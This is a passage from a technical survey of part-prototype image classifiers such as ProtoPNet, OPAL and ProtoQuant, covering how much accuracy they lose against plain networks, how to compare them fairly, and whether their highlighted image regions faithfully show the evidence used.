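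A variant of OPAL in the same paper helps separate the two effects. It keeps the fixed anchors but averages over the whole feature map and has no competition between slots, so its scores do not come from single patches. This variant scored 85.0% on birds and 90.6% on cars, against 85.6% and 90.3% for the full version. Most of OPAL's gain over the plain network therefore comes from the anchors, and making the evidence local barely changes accuracy under this recipe. For OPAL, this comparison is stronger evidence of a small accuracy loss than the comparison with the plain network.

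### Other ways to get the comparison wrong

Cropping each photograph to the bird removes most of the background and makes the bird larger. Single ProtoPNets scored between 4.4 and 5.8 percentage points higher on cropped photographs than on whole ones. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) list a similar gap in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* for ST-ProtoPNet, the network with support and trivial prototypes, which reached 86.1% with cropping and 80.6% without. A table that mixes cropped and whole-image results can create or hide a difference larger than most of the differences in dispute.

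Cropping may also change the accuracy gap between part-prototype networks and plain ones. Among the competitors that Chen and colleagues list, an uninterpretable network called B-CNN scored 85.1% with boxes and 84.1% without. If plain networks generally lose less accuracy on whole photographs than part-prototype networks do, tests on cropped birds understate the gap for users who have no boxes. One example cannot establish this, and another network in the same list, which highlights whole objects, scored 7.5 points lower without boxes.

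Combining several networks into an ensemble usually raises accuracy, with or without prototypes. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% on cropped bird images by combining three ProtoPNets that individually scored between 78.0% and 80.2%. They describe this result as on par with some of the best deep models, but most of those were single networks. A fair baseline is an ensemble of three plain networks with the same backbones as the ProtoPNets.

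Nauta and colleagues likewise base ProtoTree's claim to competitive accuracy on an ensemble of five trees. Judging by the size of a single tree, a user of the ensemble would have to inspect about 1,000 prototypes in total and follow about 40 decisions for each photograph. The ensemble therefore doesn't offer the short explanation that a single tree does.

Pretraining a backbone to distinguish animals helps it classify birds. iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs sorted by species, helps more than ImageNet, most of whose categories are not birds. Carmichael and colleagues restrict their comparison to backbones pretrained on ImageNet, and list accuracies of 81.5% for ProtoPool and 73.2% for ProtoTree. Carretero and colleagues list 85.5% and 82.2% for the same two methods. The higher figures probably come from backbones pretrained on iNaturalist.

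Janusz and colleagues list ProtoPool at 85.5%, directly below a plain ResNet-50 at 84.5%, so ProtoPool appears to gain a point. If ProtoPool's backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist and the plain ResNet-50 was not, the gain would not measure the effect of prototypes. A fair comparison would require giving the plain ResNet-50 the same pretraining.

Retraining every competitor takes a lot of compute, so researchers often copy results from earlier papers. Carretero and colleagues say they did this where published results were available. Their main table subtracts each competitor's accuracy from that of plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, whichever backbone the competitor used. It lists ProtoPNet at 79.2%, the same as its 2019 result with ResNet-34. The table gives ProtoPNet's loss as 5.0 points, but the loss against its own baseline was 3.1.

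The error can also favour the prototype network. The same table lists TesNet at 84.6% on birds, 0.4 points above the baseline given there. The 84.6% matches TesNet's published result with DenseNet-161. A plain DenseNet-161 scored 82.2% in 2019 and 85.9% in 2024, so TesNet is 2.4 points above the earlier score and 1.3 below the later one.

Accuracy figures copied from other papers can differ even for the same method and dataset. For ProtoPool on cars, Carretero and colleagues report 88.9% and Janusz and colleagues report 91.6%. A different backbone or an ensemble could explain the gap, but neither table shows which is responsible.

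A test score is trustworthy only if nobody used the test images to make decisions about the network. Carmichael and colleagues inspected the code released with ProtoPNet and found that test accuracy influences its training. They add that none of the ProtoPNet extensions they discuss, including ProtoTree, ProtoPShare, ProtoPool and TesNet, uses a separate validation set in its released code.

The resulting error is probably small for any single choice, but it grows with the number of choices. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings whose test accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the best of the ten will look almost half a point better than it is. A prototype network has many more settings to choose than a plain one, so this error tends to make its drop in accuracy look smaller than it is.

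Carmichael and colleagues tuned their own network, PixPNet, using only a validation set. It reached 81.8% accuracy on uncropped birds with its most accurate backbone and 80.1% with VGG19. A single ProtoPNet with VGG19 had reached 72.7% on uncropped birds, so other improvements can outweigh the advantage of looking at the test set. But they compare PixPNet only with other prototype networks, so we can't use their claim to have improved interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy" to judge whether PixPNet loses accuracy relative to a plain network.

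**Unequal tuning.** Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than to tune its competitors. ProtoPNeXt, the common framework from *This Looks Better than That*, corrects for this among prototype networks, but the problem also affects comparisons with plain networks. If researchers tune a prototype network for weeks and train the baseline once with default settings, part of the measured difference comes from tuning.

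Some of the competing models in published tables clearly did not train properly. Carretero and colleagues report 17.5% accuracy for ProtoTree on flowers, where the original ProtoPNet reached 92.1%, and they note that other researchers have also seen ProtoTree do badly there. The result suggests that ProtoTree can be hard to train, but it is a poor estimate of how much accuracy its design loses.

### Is there a trade-off at all?

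The people who build these networks disagree about whether interpretability has to reduce accuracy. Nauta and colleagues seem to have some doubt when they refer to the "so-called 'accuracy-interpretability trade-off'", but they also describe tuning it through ensembles and pruning, so they treat it as real in practice. Carretero and colleagues conclude that OPAL does not trade performance for interpretability. In their survey, however, Elhadri and colleagues call the models' performance uncompetitive, and Tan and colleagues find that existing networks often do worse than their black-box counterparts.

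The broadest evidence against a trade-off comes from OPAL. Carretero and colleagues tested it with nine backbones on five datasets, and it matched or beat the plain network in 39 of the 45 comparisons. The average gain was 2.9 points and the worst loss was 1.0. But the gains are largest on the datasets where the baselines look weakest, averaging 7.6 points on cars and 4.5 on birds, compared with about 1 on pets and on dogs, and 0.4 on flowers. The results are good evidence that OPAL seldom loses much accuracy under this recipe, but not that it improves on well-trained networks.

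ProtoQuant provides a better test because its baselines are stronger. Janusz and colleagues report results for three backbones on four datasets:

| Backbone | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-Small (a vision transformer) | 0.0 | −1.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The figures are the points of accuracy that ProtoQuant loses relative to the plain network, and they average about 0.25. The loss never exceeds 2 points, and ProtoQuant is more accurate than the plain network in three of the twelve comparisons. These results use the full codebook, and shorter explanations reduce accuracy further.

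Even these figures are less certain than the reported standard deviations of 0.1 or 0.2 points suggest. Janusz and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy for ProtoQuant with DeiT-Small in their main results, but 85.2% on unaltered bird photographs in a separate test of how stable the explanations are. ProtoQuant loses no accuracy against the baseline if the first figure is the right one to compare, and 1.7 points if the second is.

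The survey's verdict is consistent with these results. Many published designs score several points below a well-trained plain network, and ProtoTree with ImageNet pretraining scores more than ten points below, but the best designs come within about a point on average. This supports Rudin's modest claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy much, but not the stronger claim that prototypes make a classifier more accurate, since the largest reported gains depend on weak baselines.

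A practitioner may care more about the best black box available than about a matched one. ConvNeXt-Tiny is the most accurate plain network on birds in the two 2026 papers, at 88.4%, and ProtoQuant comes within a point of it. But ConvNeXt-Tiny is small, with about 28 million weights in its backbone. Carmichael and colleagues list 91.6% on cropped birds for ViT-NeT, which uses a larger transformer backbone. They don't count ViT-NeT as a part-prototype network because, although it learns prototypes, it processes them further and does not tie them to training patches. Someone who can use only a part-prototype network with a small backbone might therefore give up 3 or 4 points compared with what a larger model could achieve, even if the prototypes themselves did not reduce accuracy.

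### A protocol for a fair comparison

A researcher who wants to measure the cost, or a reader who wants to judge someone else's figure, can use the following procedure:

1. **Match the inputs.** Use the same backbone, pretrained weights, image size and cropping for both networks. Match the resolution of the feature map too. Janusz and colleagues note that PIP-Net alters its backbone to produce a 28-by-28 grid instead of 7-by-7, and a plain network might also benefit from the finer grid. If users will not have boxes around the objects, test on whole photographs.
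2. **Lock away the test images.** Split the official training set into a training part and a validation part, and make every decision on the validation part. This includes the number of epochs, the checkpoint and any pruning. Then retrain both networks on the whole official training set with the chosen settings, and test them once.
3. **Give both networks the same search.** Allow each the same computing time to find its own best learning rate, schedule and augmentation. Equal settings are not a substitute for an equal search.
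4. **Check the baseline.** Compare it with the best published result for the same backbone and the same inputs. A plain ConvNeXt-Tiny that reaches 84% on birds needs an explanation when another group reports 88%. So does a family of backbones whose larger members do worse than its smaller ones.
5. **Add an intermediate network.** Keep the new classification layer but remove the part that makes the evidence local, as in the variant of OPAL that averages over the feature map. This shows whether a gain or loss comes from the prototypes or from some other change to the last layer.
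6. **Compare like with like.** Set one network against one network, and an ensemble against an ensemble of the same size. Report accuracy for the version whose explanations users will actually see, after any projection and pruning.
7. **Report the uncertainty.** Train each network at least three times, and also work out how much the difference could be due to the particular test images.

The last step needs only a short calculation. Let b be the number of test images that only the plain network classifies correctly, c the number that only the prototype network does, and n the total. Then:

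cost = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

The bird dataset has about 5,800 test photographs. Suppose that only the plain network classifies 330 of them correctly, and only the prototype network classifies another 250 correctly. The prototype network's accuracy is then lower by 80/5,800, or 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 2.2 points, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

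With the same amount of disagreement, a difference of less than about 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. PIP-Net's gain of 0.1 points over the weaker ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline is a net gain of about six correctly classified photographs. The standard deviation over repeated training runs does not capture this source of error, because every run is evaluated on the same test images.

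## Finding where the lost accuracy goes

A part-prototype network differs from its matched baseline in several ways at once. It usually pools the feature map differently, it may limit how much evidence each class can use, and some designs keep the backbone frozen. A builder who sees a three-point loss in accuracy can't tell from that number which of these to change. To find out, researchers run an ablation, which means adding or removing one component at a time and retraining.

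### Keeping only the best match

An ordinary classifier averages each feature over the whole feature map, while max pooling keeps only a prototype's best match, which ignores how often the part occurs. Suppose one cell in a 7-by-7 grid matches a prototype with a score of 5 and the other 48 score 0. The maximum is 5 and the average is 0.10. If three cells score 5, the maximum is still 5, but the average triples to 0.31. The number of matches matters if two classes differ in, say, how many spots they have.

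Ordinary image classifiers average features across the image, which doesn't record how the parts relate in space either. The same limit in part-prototype networks therefore cannot explain much of the accuracy gap between the two.

Carretero and colleagues trained eleven combinations of OPAL's components, from a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny to the full method. They report that max pooling without the orthonormal anchors loses 9.86 points of accuracy on average over five datasets, while full OPAL scores 1.56 points above the baseline. The baseline is their own plain network, which is relatively weak.

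The 9.86-point figure overstates the accuracy lost to pooling. It averages three networks that lost 4.4, 4.2 and 20.9 points, and the third also applied a softmax directly to the backbone's channels. That softmax alone, with ordinary average pooling, lowered accuracy by 16.7 points. Comparing networks that differ only in their pooling shows its effect more clearly. The accuracies below are averages over the five datasets.

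| Other components present | Average pooling | Max pooling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.78% | 84.34% | −4.44 |
| Added layer | 88.62% | 84.58% | −4.04 |
| Softmax | 72.10% | 67.84% | −4.26 |
| Added layer and anchors | 90.06% | 88.38% | −1.68 |
| Added layer, anchors and softmax | 89.96% | 90.34% | +0.38 |

Max pooling lowers accuracy by about 4 points without the anchors, by 1.7 with them, and not at all with both the anchors and the softmax. But the full network still keeps only one cell per prototype slot, so it has no more information about counts than the networks that lost 4 points. The missing counts are therefore probably not the main cause of the lost accuracy on these datasets.

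Training is a more likely cause. Max pooling sends each prototype's training signal through a single cell per photograph, whereas averaging sends it through all 49. The differences between datasets also fit this explanation, since max pooling alone lowered accuracy by 12.1 points on cars but only 1.2 on dogs, and the plain networks in the same paper look most poorly trained on cars.

The effect of pooling depends on the other components, so the losses from separate ablations won't necessarily add up to the total loss. The OPAL ablation also doesn't test a network with the added layer, softmax and max pooling but no anchors, so it doesn't show how much the anchors contribute to the finished network's accuracy.

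Returning to averaging makes the prototypes less consistent. On birds, OPAL without max pooling and the softmax is almost as accurate as the full version, but its consistency score, which measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part, drops from 50.5 to 40.3.

Averaging only a prototype's highest scores is a compromise between taking the maximum and averaging them all. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) did this in *IAIA-BL*, which adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms. They averaged each prototype's top 5% of scores, which is nine cells in a 14-by-14 grid, and say this improved performance "dramatically", possibly because the training signal passes through nine cells and depends less on which one matches best. They also changed the cluster and separation terms to use nine cells, so the improvement may not come from pooling alone. Averaging over several cells suits the task,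 since the spikes that radiologists look for can occur all around the edge of a tumour. The explanation has to show all nine cells, because no single patch determines the score.

The rule that combines the prototypes' scores can similarly lose accuracy if it makes a class score depend on one prototype at a time, because this discards most of the information from the others. OPAL normally measures the ordinary distance between its list of scores and each class's anchor. Carretero and colleagues also tried a distance that uses only the largest difference in any one position. Accuracy on birds fell to 50.5%, and the average loss against the baseline was 25.7 points. Two other distances that sum the differences across the whole list worked about as well as the original.

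### Limiting the evidence for each class

Short explanations limit the evidence a class score can use. Janusz and colleagues measured this effect in bird classification with ProtoQuant, which compares patches from a frozen backbone with a shared codebook. For each species, they kept only the highest-weighted codes and set the other weights to zero. In a second version, they fine-tuned the model after this pruning.

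| Codes kept per species | Codes frozen | Pruned and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.76% | Not tested |
| 50 | 85.12% | Not tested |
| 20 | 77.48% | Not tested |
| 10 | 67.21% | 86.07% |
| 5 | 56.14% | 78.24% |
| 1 | 31.26% | 42.03% |

Keeping only ten codes per species lowers accuracy by more than 20 points without fine-tuning and by 1.7 points with it. Below about eight codes, fine-tuning no longer recovers the lost accuracy. With five codes, the fine-tuned model is 9.5 points less accurate than with its full codebook.

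#### Why frozen features need many prototypes

Janusz and colleagues attribute the steep fall to the frozen features, which spread the information that separates species over many prototypes. The original classifier added up all the channels of the feature map, so it could be trained without concentrating the evidence for a species in one place. Training the codebook doesn't concentrate that evidence either, because it groups patches by overall similarity without using the species labels.

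Suppose a scarlet tanager's chest looks different in sun, in shade and from the side, and patches showing it end up with five different codes. The classifier needs a weight for each of the five to recognise the chest reliably, so a limit of ten codes covers only two such parts. When a patch lies between several codes, the softmax also splits its score among them, so each code scores lower. Retraining the backbone can instead move all the chest patches close to one prototype.

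The features may not cause all of the lost accuracy. The table's labels suggest that fine-tuning moves the codes, and if the backbone stayed frozen throughout, its features already held enough information for ten codes per species. The poor choice of codes would then explain much of the loss. The frozen version is also at a disadvantage because the researchers deleted weights without adjusting the rest. Refitting the weights while keeping the codes fixed would separate these two causes.

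*InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) offers further evidence that frozen features can support shorter explanations. It keeps a trained backbone frozen, rotates the channels of the backbone's feature map with a learned orthogonal matrix, and treats each new channel as a prototype. The network reduces each channel to its strongest positive value minus the size of its strongest negative value, then combines the results using non-negative weights.

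On bird images, a plain ResNet-34 needed far more channels than InfoDisent to account for 95% of the contributions to a class score, although both used the same backbone. But the number of prototypes behind an InfoDisent decision isn't fixed, and the standard explanation shows only five channels, so it can leave out part of the score.

#### A small codebook is a different limit

ProtoQuant reached 86.04% on birds with a codebook of only 500 codes, because every species could use all of them. A model with a larger codebook but only ten untuned codes per species scored almost 19 points lower. ProtoQuant's accuracy levelled off at around 4,000 codes in total and was slightly lower with 128,000.

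Janusz and colleagues also tested the codebook separately from the new classification layer, by replacing each patch with its nearest code but keeping the original classification layer. This scored 84.61% with 500 codes and 87.41% with 4,000, about 3.8 points and 1 point below the plain network's 88.4%. On the same codes, ProtoQuant's own layer scored 1.4 and 0.3 points higher than the original layer. On birds, therefore, the interpretable layer does not reduce accuracy, and the losses come from a codebook that is too small or a limit per species that is too strict.

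#### How many prototypes OPAL needs

OPAL retrains its backbone and needs fewer prototypes. With one prototype per class, its average accuracy over the five datasets was 1.04 points below the plain network's. It was 1.14 points above with three, 1.56 with five and 1.04 with ten. Going from one prototype to five raised accuracy by 4.3 points on birds and 5.4 on cars, but by only 0.8 on dogs, and lowered it by 0.3 on pets. These last differences are between versions of OPAL, so the weak baseline doesn't affect them.

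Adding more prototypes per class eventually stops helping. Carretero and colleagues found that with ten per class, a few slots responded to background or other uninformative regions, and accuracy on birds was 1.1 points lower than with five. A builder can try three, five and ten per class, and choose the smallest number whose validation accuracy is within the noise of the best.

### Moving from birds to a thousand classes

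ImageNet's standard classification task has 1,000 classes, ranging from hens to clocks. A hen and a clock share no parts, so the prototypes have to cover a much wider range of things than they do for birds. Struski and colleagues say that earlier prototype models did not perform well on ImageNet. Janusz and colleagues compare ProtoQuant and InfoDisent with plain networks there:

| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoQuant | Loss | InfoDisent | Loss |
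|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | 2.99 | 67.80% | 13.05 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | 1.27 | 82.80% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 80.70% | 80.13% | 0.57 | 79.20% | 1.50 |

The plain transformer used for comparison is a version that Janusz and colleagues adapted to average its patch tokens. The original transformer classifies from its class token and scores 81.07%. The losses rise to 0.94 points for ProtoQuant and 1.87 for InfoDisent when measured against the original.

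InfoDisent's 13-point loss on ResNet-50 stands out. With the same backbone type, the method gained 0.8 points on uncropped birds and lost 0.8 on dogs, so the rotation and sparse pooling do not always hurt a ResNet-50, but evidently do more harm when the classes are numerous and varied. ResNet-50 also has more than one set of ImageNet weights. If InfoDisent started from a weaker set than the baseline's, which scored 80.85%, part of the 13-point loss comes from that difference in weights.

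Pooling can't fully explain the lost accuracy either, because ProtoQuant also keeps only each prototype's best match and loses 3 points. With ConvNeXt-Large, the two methods are almost equally accurate. The choice of interpretable layer seems to matter much less when the frozen features are good enough.

Struski and colleagues say that InfoDisent matches classical models on ImageNet. In their own results on transformers, the accuracy loss ranges from 0.1 points with MaxViT to 2.0 points with Swin-S, so the claim is fair for MaxViT but generous for Swin-S.

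OPAL reaches 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.6 points below a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny at 76.7%. The baseline is again low, since the older ResNet-50 reaches 80.85% in the ProtoQuant paper. OPAL's result is good evidence that the method can handle 1,000 classes, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy it loses.

ProtoQuant's ImageNet results use the whole codebook, and Janusz and colleagues do not report accuracy with each class limited to ten codes. On birds, that limit lowered accuracy more than everything else in the method did, so the 1 to 3 points lost here are a lower estimate of the loss with readable ImageNet explanations.

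### Medical images

Medical papers often report little or no loss of accuracy, but their test sets are too small or too easy to establish this. In *Interpretable Deep Learning Classifier by Detection of Prototypical Parts on Kidney Stones*, Flores-Araiza, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet to distinguish six types of kidney stone. With a VGG19 backbone, it scored 98% on surface views, 99% on cross-sections and 97% on a mixture. The plain VGG19 scored 99%, 100% and 100%, so the loss was at most about 3 points.

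The plain network was almost perfect on the mixed images, so the three-point drop means that ProtoPNet made at least five times as many mistakes, even allowing for rounding. AlexNet, a much older network, also scored 97% on these images, which suggests that the task is easy and that results on it are weak evidence about harder tasks.

The 9,600 patches in the test set also come from few photographs, since the whole study used only 305. Flores-Araiza and colleagues do not say whether they kept patches from the same photograph together when they divided the data. If they did not, the networks were tested partly on stones that were also in the training data. Even if they did, the test set is a fifth of the data, which is only about 61 photographs.

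They also found that several prototypes often pointed to the same training patch. This prototype collapse might account for some of the lost accuracy, though they did not test this.

Barnett and colleagues' network classifies the edge of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (spiky), and uses the result to estimate whether the mass is malignant. They started with 1,136 mammogram images from 484 patients and excluded two other types of edge, which left 516 images, 78 of them in the test set. No patient appeared in both the test set and the training data.

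IAIA-BL classified 83% of the edges correctly (95% confidence interval 75% to 92%). Barnett and colleagues observed no loss of accuracy compared with a plain VGG-16. Their finding is somewhat more convincing because they chose the VGG-16's training epoch by its accuracy on the test set, which favours the plain network.

With only 78 test images, each one accounts for 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. If each network were right on five images that the other got wrong, the measured loss would be zero, with a standard error of √10/78, or about 4 points. The 95% interval would run from an 8-point loss to an 8-point gain, so observing no loss on 78 images doesn't rule out a loss that would matter to patients.

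High accuracy can also be misleading. When Barnett and colleagues first tried an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms, it had high validation accuracy but relied on medically irrelevant regions. A network that stops using such a shortcut may score lower on test images that contain it, even though the network has become more useful.

Image size may also reduce accuracy on medical images. Elhadri and colleagues note that most of these networks use backbones trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels. Shrinking the whole image could erase the fine spikes at the edge of a tumour before the network compares the image with its prototypes. Barnett and colleagues partly avoided this problem by cropping to a region that radiologists had marked, so their accuracy depends on someone finding the mass first.

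### From symptom to remedy

Before looking for a cause, a builder should check that the accuracy loss is larger than its margin of error and that the baseline is properly trained.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy recovers when averaging replaces max pooling | The training signal reaches too few cells, or counts matter | Average the top few cells and show them all; or try fixed anchors with competition between prototypes |
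| Accuracy is good with all prototypes but collapses when each class keeps ten | The evidence is spread over many prototypes | Refit the weights, then fine-tune the prototypes; if that fails, retrain the backbone |
| The original classification layer also does badly when codes replace the patches | The codebook is too small | Add codes until validation accuracy levels off |
| Accuracy rises sharply between one prototype per class and three | One part is not enough to identify a class | Use three to five, and stop when new prototypes show background |
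| The loss is small on birds but large on ImageNet | The frozen features are too weak for so many varied classes | Use a stronger backbone before redesigning the prototypes |
| Fine details are invisible in the resized image | The input resolution is too low | Crop to the relevant region or use larger images, for the baseline as well |
| A few test images decide whether there is a loss | The test set is too small | Rotate the test set so that every patient serves in it once, and report the interval |

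## Checking that the highlighted regions are the ones the network used

When ProtoPNet gives a woodpecker's head a similarity score of 6.499, it uses that exact number to compute the class score. The location of the rectangle around the head is less certain. ProtoPNet places the rectangle by enlarging the grid of similarity scores to the size of the image, which is accurate only if each latent patch represents the pixels at the same position. The training objective doesn't enforce this.

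### How much of the photograph affects one latent patch

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can affect it. In a convolutional network, it grows with every layer. VGG16, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, has five blocks of convolutions, each followed by pooling. Each convolution combines every grid position with its immediate neighbours, which widens the field by twice the spacing between positions. Pooling widens the field by one spacing and then doubles the spacing. The widths below are in pixels.

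| Block | Convolutions | Width of the receptive field | Step between neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 44 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 100 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 212 | 32 |

ProtoPNet's added layers process each cell separately, so the last row also applies to the patches that ProtoPNet compares with prototypes. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, the middle cell of the grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide but depends on a square 212 pixels wide, or 90% of the picture. A corner cell depends on only 30%, because most of its receptive field lies outside the photograph.

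The share averages 52.5% over all 49 cells, the same figure Carmichael and colleagues list for VGG16. They list 70.4% for VGG19 and 100% for most of the other backbones used in this field. A share of 100% means that every latent patch can depend on every pixel.

A cell's receptive field shows which pixels can affect it, but not how much each one does. Pixels near the centre usually have more effect because more paths through the layers connect them to the cell. This is probably why the rectangles so often cover something sensible.

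Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, prove that the highlighted regions are not guaranteed to be the ones the network used. They construct a tiny network with two convolutional layers, each of which shifts the image down and to the right, so a bright pixel in the top left corner of the input activates the bottom right cell of the output. Enlarging the output to the size of the image would highlight the wrong corner. Carmichael and colleagues similarly point out that swapping the rows and columns of the feature map would move the highlighted regions but leave every prediction unchanged, because ProtoPNet ignores where a prototype's highest score occurred.

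Both examples are artificial. They show that the rectangle can be wrong, but measuring how wrong it is in a trained network takes an experiment.

### PixPNet: limiting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues' network, PixPNet, addresses the problem in two ways. First, its maps show more accurately which pixels each similarity score depends on. Software computes the exact receptive field of every cell, then assigns the cell's score to all the pixels in that field. Where fields overlap, each pixel takes the highest score. The map therefore highlights half the photograph if the best-matching cell depends on that much of it.

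Such a map is of little use unless the fields are small, so the second change is to take the features from an earlier layer of the backbone. Carmichael and colleagues tested many networks on a ten-class subset of ImageNet to find layers with small fields and good accuracy. They also simplified the last layer so that a species' total is the plain sum of its own ten scores.

To compare their maps with the enlarged ones, they start from an image of random noise and restore the original pixels one at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. The prototype's similarity score recovers sooner with a better map. The results below are for uncropped bird photographs.

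| Backbone and last pooling step kept | Average share of the photograph behind one cell | Accuracy | Pixels restored before the score recovers, PixPNet's map | The same, enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16, fourth | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG19, fourth | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG13, fifth | 33.5% | 78.1% | 29.5% | 99.2% |
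| VGG16, fifth | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19, fifth | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The last column makes the enlarged maps look worse than they are, because it counts the pixels needed for a full recovery. Carmichael and colleagues also measure the average similarity score over the whole restoration, where a value near 1 means the score returned almost at once. On these six backbones, the enlarged maps reach between 0.80 and 0.89, and PixPNet's maps between 0.90 and 1.02, so much of the score comes back early with either map. The enlarged maps include many of the important pixels but miss others. They do much worse on a shortened ResNet-50, reaching 0.42 compared with 0.58 for PixPNet's map.

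The accuracy column shows that accuracy is lower when localisation is more precise. PixPNet's most accurate version scores 81.8%, but every one of its latent patches can depend on the whole photograph. When a patch can depend on only about a tenth of the photograph on average, accuracy is 6.4 points lower. Some of that loss may come from using a shallower network, since Carmichael and colleagues shrink the receptive fields by removing layers.

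"Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks" describes PixPNet as the only part-prototype network that truly localises to object parts. This is fair for the versions with small receptive fields, but a field that covers half the photograph is too large to isolate a part of a bird. In places, the published version refers to "image parts" instead, which is closer to what the method guarantees.

### ProtoPFaith: dividing the score among the pixels

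Wolf and colleagues keep the deep backbone and replace the picture. Their method, ProtoPFaith, calculates how much each pixel contributed to the distance between a prototype and its nearest latent patch. It uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and divide a joint result among the players. Here the players are pixels, and the contribution of pixel i is:

ψᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|!] · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

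P is the set of all pixels, S runs over every subset that leaves out pixel i, and f(S) is the distance when only the pixels in S are visible and a fixed baseline value replaces the rest. The formula averages the effect of revealing pixel i over every possible order of revealing the pixels.

Suppose a photograph has only two regions, a head and a branch. The squared distance to a head prototype is 1.0 with both hidden, 0.4 with only the head visible, 0.9 with only the branch visible and 0.1 with both visible. Revealing the head lowers the distance by 0.6 if it is revealed first and by 0.8 if it is revealed second, so its contribution is the average change, −0.7. Revealing the branch lowers the distance by 0.3 if it is revealed second and by 0.1 if it is revealed first, so its contribution is −0.2. The two contributions add up to the whole drop of 0.9. More than a fifth of that drop comes from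 the branch, which a rectangle around the head would not show.

Shapley values have several properties that Wolf and colleagues require of a faithful explanation and that ProtoPNet's maps lack. The contributions add up to the total change, and a pixel's value is zero if and only if the pixel has no influence. ProtoPNet's map can highlight irrelevant pixels, and its cut-off at the 95th percentile can hide pixels that matter.

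Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute because the number of subsets doubles with every added pixel. ProtoPFaith approximates them with DASP, an existing method that replaces the network's layers with versions that process averages and variances, so it needs only a few evaluations. The guarantees of Shapley values therefore hold only approximately for these estimates. The estimates also depend on the baseline, because a photograph with most of its pixels replaced is unlike anything in the training data.

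Wolf and colleagues also remove the logarithm from the similarity score, which makes the class totals linear in the distances. This changes the network's calculations, so a builder should decide before training whether to remove the logarithm.

ProtoPFaith was tested on birds, dogs and chest X-rays with five backbones. The measure, the area over the perturbation curve, tracks how much the output changes as a program alters the pixels that a map ranks highest. ProtoPFaith's maps scored more than 1,000 times higher than ProtoPNet's in every experiment. A ratio that large suggests that ProtoPNet's score was close to zero, so it is strong evidence against ProtoPNet's maps but does not show how good ProtoPFaith's are. Because ProtoPFaith does not change the network, its map can reveal that a prototype for a bird's head depends on the branch but cannot correct it.

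### Changing the picture outside the box

A more direct test is to alter the photograph everywhere except in the highlighted region. If the region is the only evidence for the score, the score should not move. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, turned this idea into a standard procedure for the bird test set:

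1. Find the prototype with the highest score in the photograph, and draw the smallest box around the top 10% of its enlarged map.
2. Use gradient descent to find small changes to the pixels outside the box that lower this prototype's score as far as possible. The pixels inside stay the same.
3. Run the altered photograph through the network and compare the results.

The benchmark reports four numbers. Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's score falls. Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap is their shared area divided by the area they cover together. Rank change is the average increase in the number of prototypes from other species that score higher than this one. Accuracy change is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

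Janusz and colleagues list these results for several networks, which use different backbones:

| Network | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
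| ProtoQuant (ConvNeXt-Tiny) | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.3 | 87.9% | 86.2% |

ProtoPNet loses 8.2 points of accuracy, although no pixels in the region it highlighted have changed. The exact figures may be wrong, because the same table gives ProtoTree an identical row except for the location change (27.7%). One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

The row for InfoDisent is also odd. It shows an activation change of 0.11 and a location change of 0.37, but an accuracy loss of 16.5 points. If the first two numbers are fractions in a table of percentages, the score fell by 11% and the box moved by 37%, which would fit the large loss much better. ProtoQuant's activation change of 0.07 on a transformer may also be a fraction.

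Activation changes are hard to compare across designs, even in the same units, because they depend on the similarity formula. If the cosine similarity between a patch and a prototype, both of length 1, falls from 0.90 to 0.87, TesNet's cosine score drops by about 3%, while ProtoPNet's logarithmic score for the same vectors drops by about 12%. This difference in scale may explain some of the gap between the two networks in the table.

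Accuracy change is easier to compare but harder to interpret, because the area outside one prototype's box includes parts of the bird that other prototypes match. Accuracy could therefore fall even if every prototype depended only on its own box.

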